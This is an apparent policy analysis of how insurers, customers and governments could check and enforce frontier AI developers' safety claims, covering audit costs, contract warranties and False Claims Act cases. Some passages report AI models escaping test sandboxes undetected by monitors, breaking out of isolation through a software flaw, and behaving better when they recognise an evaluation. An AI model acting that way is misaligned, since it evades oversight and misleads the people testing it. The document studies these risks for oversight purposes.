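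The promised checks would not have stopped every escape. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Even if all ten connection attempts had failed before such a test, the models could still have got out. The developer would then have broken the warranty's first sentence despite doing every check it had promised. Its lawyers would probably try to remove that sentence and promise only the checks, which the developer can control but which matter less to the people the models might harm.

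If developers promised only what others can test, they would favour safeguards that are easy to count. For example, a fixed schedule can reward a poor test done on time over a good one finished three days late. The public would also lose useful judgments. Anthropic's change of rating from "very low" to "low" is nearly impossible to prove false, but an insurer can learn from it that the people who know the models best have become more worried. An insurer could ask for such ratings and the reasons for them, and agree that the developer will lose cover over a rating only if it did not believe what it wrote.

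## What does it cost to check an AI developer's safety controls?

A thorough check of a frontier developer's safety controls could easily cost a few million dollars and take months. By comparison, the US Defense Department estimates that an outside assessment of an ordinary contractor's cybersecurity costs a little over $100,000. AI developers' systems are more secret and change faster, and fewer people know how to assess them. Claims about how a model behaves are the hardest to check, because recent models often detect signs that they are being tested.

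### Where the money and time go

The auditor's fee is the most visible cost. If an insurer hires six specialists for five months, each at a rate of $400,000 a year, the fee is $1 million. The developer's engineers also have to answer questions and find records, and if their time costs another $1 million, the total is $2 million. These figures are illustrative, but a team of six is realistic. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

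Giving inspectors access also creates risks for the developer. An inspector who learns how a company guards its model weights could leak the details to a thief. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A developer will therefore want a say over who inspects its systems and what those inspectors publish.

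Delay matters because models change quickly. On 5 November, METR published a review of the risks from models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. Four days later, Anthropic released new flagship models. An insurer that insisted on a similar review before signing could keep a developer waiting for months, then receive a report on models the developer had already replaced.

A check can also produce the wrong answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms lack a control they say they have. An auditor catches 80 of them but wrongly fails 45 of the 900 honest firms. Of the 125 firms that fail, 36 per cent told the truth, so an insurer that voided all 125 firms' policies would lose some lawsuits. The other 20 firms that lack the control pass the audit.

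Anthropic made this kind of mistake in its first search for its models' hacking incidents, which missed the one from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search relied on an AI agent, and staff found the missing test runs in August while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, before METR had read anything.

### What each method can establish

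| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the developer will state in writing | Whether the statement is true | A few hours of the developer's time |
| Outside scan | Whether public servers run old software, or the public model answers a forbidden request | Who can export model weights, or what staff do with internal models | Little money and no inside access |
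| Document review | Whether a policy exists, and whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions | Whether staff follow the policy, or what the documents leave out | Experts and confidential documents |
| On-site audit | How systems are configured during the visit, and what past records show | What happens after the auditors leave | Months of expert time and broad access |
| Continuous technical evidence | Whether a control stayed on throughout the policy | Whether the control works, or whether the data feed is complete | Software that collects the evidence, and someone to check it |

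An insurer can combine these methods. To test the claim that two people approve every export of model weights, it could read the developer's answer and its written policy, then send an auditor to attempt an export with only one approval. The log of past exports would show whether staff had followed the rule over the previous year, and a regular feed from that log would show whether they still followed it six months into the insurance policy. But the developer produces the log, so the auditor also has to look for exports that bypassed it.

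An outside audit would cost less if the company had good internal auditors, because the outsider could build on their work. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks and gave seven of them 0 per cent for internal audit. Some of those seven companies may have internal auditors whom their frameworks don't mention, but at any that have none, an outside auditor has to start from scratch.

### How defence contractors scored themselves

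The US Defense Department has tried relying on suppliers' own accounts of their security. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, the federal standards agency. In 2019 the department's Inspector General reported that contractors were not implementing them consistently.

From November 2020, the department required contractors to score themselves and submit the scores. A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it doesn't meet, so the lowest possible score is −203. When government assessors examined contractors directly, most of the firms fell short of the full 110 requirements. The rate of false scores may be lower, since a firm that honestly gives itself 60 has fallen short on security but told the truth. The assessors also didn't choose firms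 at random. But individual errors could be large. One contractor, which later settled a case under the False Claims Act, had reported a score of 104, but a consultant's assessment put it at −142.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. Firms at Level 1, which hold only basic contract information, still assess themselves. At Level 2, most firms need a certificate from an authorised outside assessor every three years, and at Level 3, government assessors carry out the assessment. A senior official at the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies.

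The department's 2024 rule gives estimates for Level 2, covering one three-year assessment and the yearly affirmations:

| Size of contractor | Self-assessment | Outside assessment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About $37,000 | About $105,000 | $68,000 |
| Larger | About $49,000 | About $118,000 | $69,000 |

These estimates exclude the cost of the controls themselves, because contractors were already supposed to have them. On that basis, outside assessment costs roughly two to three times as much as self-assessment. That seems modest for a firm with a defence contract worth tens of millions of dollars, but it is a heavy cost for a small supplier that might win one contract a year.

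The department began adding CMMC to new contracts on 10 November 2025, relying mostly on self-assessments in the first year. Under the rule, the second phase was to start on 10 November 2026, when outside certificates would become a normal condition of winning Level 2 contracts, with full use in November 2028. A shortage of assessors may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. The department estimated in the rule that more than 76,000 firms would need a Level 2 certificate, but fewer than 100 assessment firms were authorised when the rollout began. To assess 76,000 contractors every three years, each of 100 firms would have to finish about one assessment every working day.

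Civilian agencies tried a cheaper method. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, the White House budget office told agencies to get attestations from the makers of software they used. A company's chief executive or a designated employee signed a form, published in March 2024, stating that the company followed certain secure development practices, such as using multi-factor authentication in the systems where it built its software. Companies did not need an outside assessment, but they could submit one instead of signing.

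An executive order of January 2025 would have added evidence to the attestations and had the government's cybersecurity agency check some of them. A new administration removed those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, calling the process burdensome and unproven, and let each agency decide whether to keep using the form. The form had no inspection programme, so there is no error rate to compare with the defence contractors', and its supporters had no figures to answer any charge that it was useless paperwork.

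Defence assessors also work from a fixed list of 110 requirements, which an AI auditor would not have. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluators at AI companies. An auditor would first have to decide what to test, so $118,000 is probably far too low an estimate for a frontier developer.

### What METR found with different amounts of access

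*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

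Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insurer that read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. An insurer could avoid this by asking for the internal version before signing. In California, a developer that withheld such examples from its insurer might also be guilty of concealment.

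METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but in the published version Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. An insurer reading the published version couldn't examine the redacted evidence and would have to trust METR's judgment.

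Greater access didn't settle every question either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. An insurer couldn't void a policy on a finding this uncertain, even after paying for months of work.

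Other developers have also accepted some outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### Why a model's behaviour is harder to check than a server's settings

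An encryption setting does not change because an auditor looks at it. Staff might correct it the day before a scheduled visit, but earlier records could reveal that. To test a claim about a model's behaviour, such as "our model does not cheat on its tasks", the auditor instead gives the model a sample of tasks and assumes that it will behave the same way in real use. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, the result will be misleading.

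The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the institute warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of episodes in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't show how often the tests were misleading. Anthropic's own audits use tools that read a model's internal states to look for a link between awareness of a test and behaviour. This awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should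 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change greatly when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, in an environment designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

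The author spent a couple of days on this research and calls it very tentative. If the findings are right, an auditor who saw only the 7 per cent figure would underestimate the cheating almost fivefold. Even 34 per cent might be wrong for ordinary use, since the model could have suspected a test without being told. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

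Developers can make both kinds of claim about monitoring. "Our monitor reads every action the model takes" concerns configuration, but "our monitor would catch a model trying to escape" depends on what the model does. AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. The figure for earlier models was below 15 per cent.

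AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The model refused to try to escape in 64 per cent of episodes, and it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Still, a monitor that caught most attempts by last year's models may miss many more by this year's, even if nobody has changed its settings.

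An insurer can allow for this by making cover depend on things an auditor can confirm, such as whether the developer ran a specified test and reported every result. The insurer can also use the results to set the premium, but would be unwise to treat a good result as proof of how the model will behave.

### Who would do the audits, and who would pay them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An insurer could require a specific level in a policy instead of a vaguely defined "independent audit".

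There may be too few people to do such audits. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year, and other buyers will want the same specialists. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A large consultancy can supply staff quickly, but many of them would have to learn how AI evaluations go wrong.

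Developers also usually choose and pay their own evaluators. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this to how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could shop around for a favourable rating, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. Weil expects the same pressure under proposals for governments to license private verifiers to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers.

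Weil argues that to revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, a government would need experts who could second-guess technical judgments, and that a government with such experts would have much less reason to hire private verifiers. Outside assessors under CMMC also have a reason to be lenient, since the defence contractors they assess choose and pay them. But CMMC's fixed requirements make a lenient assessment easier to spot.

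Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. Stanciuc reports that the company pays Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Evaluators face pressure from more than money. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

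METR publicly called Anthropic's report far from adequate in its October review, which is some evidence against the charge that METR can't be critical. The objection about authority is harder to answer. An insurer could help by making the auditor's access a condition of the policy, so that a developer would lose its cover if it shut out a critical auditor.

Weil would go further and require developers to buy liability insurance, with the insurer choosing the auditor. An insurer that accepted a flattering report would pay for the mistake in claims, and it could charge more when a developer's systems were hard to assess. This is a better incentive than an auditor's fear for its reputation, at least for losses the insurer can afford. Weil concedes that the incentive doesn't work for the most extreme catastrophes, because the losses would be too large for the insurer to pay and too unlikely to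 affect the premium. He therefore recommends that insurers disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the remaining risks.

### When to check

An insurer can check every applicant's safety controls before signing, check some firms at random during the policy, or check only those that file a claim. The cheapest option that still deters lying depends on how often firms file claims and how heavily the insurer can penalise a false answer.

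The table compares two policies from the earlier examples, assuming for simplicity that a check always reveals the truth. In the cyber case, a check costs $50,000, lying saves a firm $200,000, and 10 per cent of firms claim on a $10 million policy. In the AI case, a check costs $2 million, lying saves a developer $1 million, and the chance of a claim on a $100 million policy is 0.1 per cent. For random checks, the policy sets a penalty of five times what the lie saved.

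| When the insurer checks | Average cost per cyber policy | Average cost per AI policy | Does it deter lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing, every applicant | $50,000 | $2 million | Yes, in both cases |
| At random, slightly more than one in five | About $10,000 | About $400,000 | Yes, in both cases |
| Only after a claim | $5,000 | $2,000 | Only in the cyber case |

Waiting for a claim before investigating is the best choice for the cyber insurer. A liar saves $200,000 but loses $1 million of cover on average, and the insurer pays for few investigations. For the AI insurer, a claim is so unlikely that waiting costs very little but doesn't deter lying. If the catastrophe does happen, the investigation comes too late to help the victims, and the attack or accident may have destroyed the records the insurer needs.

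Random checks are the cheapest method that deters the AI developer, but their cost depends on the size of the penalty. If an insurer could collect at most $1 million, it would have to check every developer every year to deter them, and random checks would cost as much as checking before signing. American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment far larger than the loss it is meant to compensate, so they might not enforce the $5 million penalty. An insurer could use a higher premium or a larger deductible (the part of each loss that the insured pays) to similar effect.

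With so few frontier developers, choosing one in five each year would leave some unchecked for a long time. The insurer could instead visit all of them and test a random fifth of each one's controls. This would cost more than $400,000 per developer, since each visit has fixed costs, but no developer could be sure that a particular control would go untested.

Checking everyone before signing makes sense when the check is cheap. If an outside scan costs $500, scanning every cyber applicant costs a tenth as much as waiting for claims and investigating them. Checking everyone also makes sense when the insurer can't enforce a penalty, or when several buyers can share one report. If 20 insurers and large customters split the cost of a $2 million audit, each pays $100,000. They would still need random checks or continuous evidence to learn whether the developer switched off a control after the auditors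 left.

Even an insurer that understands all this may check too little when an accident could be catastrophic. Suppose a missing control raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and a $2 million audit would lead the developer to install it. The audit would prevent an average of $40 million of harm a year. But an insurer whose policy limit is $100 million would save only $400,000 a year, so it would lose money by paying for the audit.

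## Can customers and governments enforce safety statements through their contracts?

Customers and governments can enforce a developer's safety statement if they get it into a contract. Developers' standard terms rarely include such statements, and usually cap what a customer can recover at about a year's fees. The US government has a stronger remedy under the False Claims Act. It can recover three times its loss from a company that knowingly misled it to get paid, and an employee of the company can start the case.

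### Who has a right to sue

In a contract, each side gives or promises something. People who read a developer's published safety framework promise nothing in return, so they usually have no contract to enforce. American courts have treated privacy policies similarly. In 2004, passengers sued Northwest Airlines for giving their data to NASA despite the airline's online privacy policy. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim, partly because broad statements of company policy don't usually create contracts and partly because the passengers had not alleged that they read the policy.

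A very definite public promise can be an exception. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), a company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. The English Court of Appeal made it pay. A developer that offered $50,000 to anyone who found an unencrypted copy of its model weights might be bound in the same way, but safety frameworks don't contain offers like that.

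A customer is in a better position if its contract quotes the framework or attaches a dated copy. A statement in the framework can then work as a commercial warranty, and under New York's *CBS* decision the customer need not have believed it. A customer that merely read the framework before signing could sue for misrepresentation instead. But many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, which states that the document includes everything the two sides agreed to. This generally keeps the framework out of the contract, although it doesn't always prevent a claim for fraud.

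US securities law lets people who buy shares issued under a registration statement sue the company if the statement contained a material falsehood. They don't need a contract with the company or proof that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic's shareholders gained this right when the company went public in November 2026. The law compensates them for a fall in the share price, but not for harm a model does to other people.

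An outsider can sometimes enforce a contract if the parties to it intended the outsider to benefit. For example, an injured patient could sue if a hospital's contract with a developer stated that patients could enforce the developer's safety promises. Patients could not sue if the contract benefited them only incidentally, and commercial contracts often rule out any claims by outsiders.

### What developers' standard terms promise

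Large customers can negotiate their contracts, but a small business usually has to accept the terms a developer publishes. In its commercial terms of mid-2025, Anthropic warranted little more than its authority to make the contract. It provided the service "as is" and excluded liability for indirect losses such as lost profits.

In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, and promised to run a security programme to protect customers' content. It disclaimed other warranties. A customer might argue that a system card counts as documentation, so a false statement in the card would breach the warranty. OpenAI would probably reply that documentation means the instructions for using the service.

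Neither set of terms promised that the company would follow its own safety framework. The security promises covered the customer's data, so they would not help a customer worried about stolen model weights or misuse by other people. Both companies revise their terms, so a customer should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

Both companies also capped most claims at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. If a business paid a developer $300,000 a year and lost $5 million because the developer had switched off a safety control, it could recover at most $300,000 under such a cap. A customer that could prove a deliberate lie might recover more, because California, where both companies are based, doesn't let companies use contracts to avoid liability for their own fraud.

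Even if the cap on each customer's claim is small, the claims can add up to a large sum for the developer. If customers who together provide 1 per cent of a developer's $50 billion annual revenue each won the full capped amount, the developer would owe $500 million. That is 500 times the maximum fine for a first violation of the state AI acts. But each customer would have to prove a breach and a loss, and few would sue over a small sum.

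A business that pays only for what it uses can also switch to another developer without proving anything. A right to terminate is worth more to a customer that has committed to spend a fixed amount over several years, because without one it would have to keep paying a developer it no longer trusted.

### Suing a software vendor over promised safeguards

Blackbaud, a software company, stored information about donors for schools and charities. In 2020, a criminal spent several months in its systems, copied customers' data and demanded a ransom. In July, Blackbaud announced the attack on its website and told clients they didn't need to do anything, saying that nobody had accessed their donors' personal information. In September, it admitted that the criminal might have accessed some unencrypted bank details and social security numbers.

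In its contracts, Blackbaud promised safeguards against unauthorised access, "commercially reasonable" security procedures, a plan for responding to breaches and notice of any breach within 72 hours. Many clients hired their own investigators and lawyers, and claimed the cost from their insurers. Travelers, which had sued ICS over its login security, paid more than $1.5 million, and three other insurers together paid more than $600,000.

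The insurers then sued Blackbaud under their right of subrogation, which lets an insurer that has paid a claim take its client's place and sue whoever caused the loss. They alleged that Blackbaud had kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers without installing security updates, and had ignored warnings from one of its own analysts. It also hadn't required customers to use multi-factor authentication, so the criminal could get in with one customer's password.

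A lower court in Delaware dismissed the case twice. It held that the insurers had to describe each client's claim separately and had not adequately linked the clients' costs to any term of the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on 13 February 2026 in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*. Chief Justice Seitz (2026) applied New York law, which governed the contracts. Under that law, a claim for breach requires a contract, performance by the party suing, a breach by the other side and resulting damages, and he found that the insurers had alleged all four.

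The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide it. The insurers still have to prove that Blackbaud broke its promises and that the breach was a "substantial factor" in causing the clients' costs. Blackbaud can argue that its security was commercially reasonable, and Seitz noted that it could also try to rely on any limits on damages in its contracts.

The case is encouraging for customers with small losses. The four insurers covered 97 of Blackbaud's clients and paid an average of about $22,000 for each. A school is unlikely to sue over that amount, but an insurer can combine many such claims into one lawsuit. If an AI developer broke the same promise to hundreds of insured businesses, their insurers might also sue over the combined claims.

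Public enforcement has cost Blackbaud much more so far. It agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $3 million over misleading disclosures and paid state attorneys general $49 million. Together, those sums are more than 20 times what the insurers had paid their clients.

### When the customer and the vendor have no contract

Zoll, a medical device company, bought email services from Fusion, which used archiving technology from Barracuda Networks. In 2018, a breach at Barracuda exposed health information about Zoll's patients, who sued Zoll and won a settlement. Fusion's insurer, Axis, took over the claims that Zoll and Fusion had against Barracuda.

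A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims on 20 November 2025 in *Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks, Inc* (Judge Gelpí, 2025). Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, so Axis argued that fairness required Barracuda to reimburse Zoll for the settlement. Massachusetts law allows this only when one party has been held legally responsible for another's wrongdoing because of their relationship, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The court called Barracuda "an independent contractor's independent contractor" and found it too distant from Zoll.

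Fusion did have a contract with Barracuda, but it had not met one of the contract's conditions. Barracuda had allowed Fusion to resell its service on condition that Fusion's contracts with customers limited Barracuda's liability, and the contract with Zoll did not. Axis argued that Barracuda had waived this condition by never using its right to audit Fusion's contracts. The court held that Barracuda had no duty to audit, so not auditing didn't waive the condition. Its contract with Fusion also stated that Barracuda would not lose a right by failing to use it.

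Barracuda had apparently never looked at Fusion's contracts, whereas the malpractice insurer Integris had seen the gaps in its applicants' forms. A business that buys from an AI developer should therefore include an audit right and a clause like Barracuda's in its contract, so that the developer can't argue the business gave up its rights by not checking.

The lawyers Bortnick and Michaud argue in Claims Journal that the two decisions are consistent, because Blackbaud's clients had contracts with Blackbaud and Zoll had none with Barracuda. This seems right, and the distinction matters for AI because many businesses get a model through a cloud company or as part of another firm's software. If the developer's false statement harms such a business, the business's contract claim is probably against the intermediary.

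Zoll had tried to deal with this problem through its agreement with Fusion, which required Fusion to make its subcontractors accept the same restrictions on patients' data, but there was no evidence that Fusion ever ensured Barracuda complied. A customer buying AI through an intermediary could ask to see the developer's signed promise, or have the contract name the customer as someone entitled to enforce that promise.

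### How the False Claims Act works

The False Claims Act dates from the American Civil War, when suppliers cheated the Union army. To win a case under its main provisions, the government has to show that:

- the company made a false claim for payment, or a false statement connected with one
- it acted "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth
- the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay.

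The company then owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An honest mistake does not make a company liable, so the act is harder to use than insurance rescission in California, New York or Illinois. But a manager who answers detailed security questions without checking, like the head of IT at the German timber wholesaler, might well be reckless.

A company can make a false claim by leaving out an important fact. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed a public health programme for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The US Supreme Court held that a bill can be misleading if it describes a service but omits a failure to meet an important requirement. The Court also called the materiality test "demanding" and said that if the government knows about a failure and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that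 the failure was not material.

In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money, typically 15 to 30 per cent, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). That share gives engineers a financial reason to report that a safety control doesn't exist. But an employee who provides the evidence for a case under the state AI acts gets no share of the penalty.

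### What contractors paid in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department has used the act against companies that allegedly failed to meet security requirements. All the companies in the table settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

| Company | Settlement | What the company allegedly did | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Raytheon failed to meet security requirements in defence contracts between 2015 and 2021 | A former director of engineering sued |
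| Illumina | $9.8 million | It sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with security weaknesses and said that they met standards they did not meet | A whistleblower sued |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant | $1.75 million | Aero Turbine failed to meet security requirements in an Air Force contract | The companies reported themselves |
| LOGZONE | $507,144 | It lacked required controls while working on two Navy contracts | Government assessors tested its controls |
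| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | One network failed to meet a defence contract's requirements between April 2020 and December 2023 | A former employee sued |

LOGZONE's case contains the clearest false statement. The company gave itself a perfect 110 in the Defense Department's self-assessment, the National Law Review reports. Government assessors later gave it −170, close to the lowest possible score, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

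Illumina's case is closer to that of an AI developer, because the alleged weaknesses were in a product it sold. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* says the allegations covered sales to defence and civilian agencies from February 2016 to September 2023.

Honeywell agreed to pay $2,042,518.80 to settle, of which $972,628 was restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026). The total was 2.1 times the restitution, so a company that settles may pay less than triple damages. According to GRC Report, Rachel Tenney, the former employee who sued, will receive $375,823, or about 18 per cent of the total. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* presents the case as a sign that cybersecurity compliance now also depends on whether a company describes itself accurately.

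The Raytheon case began when Branson Kenneth Fowler, the company's former director of engineering, filed a suit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025). The Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group* explains that Nightwing was part of the settlement because Nightwing included the business that Raytheon's parent company had sold in March 2024, years after the alleged failures. Mayer Brown (2026) concludes that buyers should look for this kind of liability before they acquire a company. The same would apply to anyone buying an AI developer that had misled an agency.

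Companies can improve their position by admitting a problem. In the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm*, the government credited Aero Turbine and Gallant with taking significant steps to cooperate. Such credit gives a developer some reason to look for faults in its own controls, whereas an insured developer that finds one may give its insurer grounds to rescind the policy.

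The act can also reach companies that have no contract with the government. Swiss Automation, which made parts for defence contractors, paid $421,234 over allegations that it had failed to protect drawings of those parts. The Department of Justice alleged in *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* that the company had caused others to submit false claims. The government can therefore avoid the problem that defeated Zoll. A developer that lied to a defence contractor about its controls could be liable if the contractor included the false statement in a bill to the government.

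Whistleblower suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida ruled that private people could not bring them under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must choose its officers. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent the case back to the judge to consider two other constitutional objections, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that similar challenges are pending in two other appeals courts. If such challenges succeed, the government could still sue, as it did in LOGZONE's case, but it would have to find more of the false statements itself.

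### Would a false AI safety statement qualify?

Suppose an agency pays a developer $1 million a month for a model. The contract requires filters against biological weapons requests on every version that the agency's staff use, and the developer said in its bid that it had them. But the filters don't run on one version for six months. An engineer tells a manager after the first month, but the developer keeps billing the agency without fixing the problem or disclosing it.

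| Element | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| Claim for payment | Yes, the developer sent six monthly bills |
| Falsity | Probably, because the bills concealed a failure to meet a specific requirement |
| Knowledge | Probably not for the first month, but probably yes for the other five |
| Materiality | Probably, if the agency would have refused to pay or demanded a fix |

The agency paid $5 million in those five months. If the missing filters made the service worth 20 per cent less, the agency lost $1 million and the developer owes $3 million, plus penalties. The engineer could receive between $450,000 and $900,000 for bringing the case. If a court decided that the service was worthless without the filters, the developer would owe $15 million.

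The government would have a much weaker case if the false statement appeared only in the developer's published framework and neither the bid nor the contract mentioned it. It would have to show that the statement influenced its decision to pay. Like an insurer, it would also struggle to prove that a judgment such as "the risk is low" was false.

A low contract price can also weaken the deterrent. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their products to federal agencies for a nominal $1. Tripling a $1 loss yields only $3 in damages, so most of the deterrent would have to come from the penalties for each false claim or from any further losses the agency could prove. The act also compensates the government only for its own losses, so if criminals used the unfiltered version to hurt people, the victims would get nothing from the case.

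### What federal AI contracts now require

In July 2025, the president ordered agencies not to buy AI models that incorporate what the order called ideological biases. The White House budget office followed with purchasing guidance in December, and the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) applied that guidance to the department's contracts from 8 May 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 drafting its own contract clause for large language models.

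A disputed term in the March draft made the contractor pay the reasonable cost of removing a model if the agency ended the contract because the model didn't meet the government's "Unbiased AI Principles". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out that this draft set no limit on the cost and gave the contractor no time to fix the problem. In June, GSA added a limit and made the contractor liable only if it had received written notice and failed to fix the problem.

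Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause limits the contractor's share of removal costs to 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. If an agency cancels an $8 million order for cause and removing the model costs $3 million, the contractor pays up to $2 million and the agency pays the rest. The limit covers only removal costs, so it wouldn't necessarily restrict what the government could recover under the False Claims Act.

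Several other terms bear on what a developer says about its safety controls:

- The contractor must tell the government within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails.
- It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- The government may run automated tests of the model's safety and truthfulness, and may suspend its use at any time.
- The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

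The seven-day rule is useful because compliance can be checked against dates. If the developer's records show that it weakened a filter on 1 March and it had not told the government by 8 March, it has probably broken the rule, although the two sides could still argue about whether the change was material. Other terms are harder to enforce. The contractor only has to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate and objective, so an inaccurate answer would not prove a breach.

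The government's right to test could also weaken a later case. If an agency finds through testing that a safeguard is missing but keeps paying, the developer can cite *Escobar* and argue that the safeguard wasn't material. An agency that finds a fault should therefore object in writing or suspend the model, much as an insurer that finds a false answer should stop accepting premiums.

The contractor may be a reseller rather than the developer. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a reseller must pass most of the clause on to subcontractors that develop or run the model and handle government data. It must also demonstrate compliance with evidence such as those subcontractors' attestations. GSA is relying on attestations for AI in the same year that the White House budget office dropped its government-wide requirement that software makers provide them.

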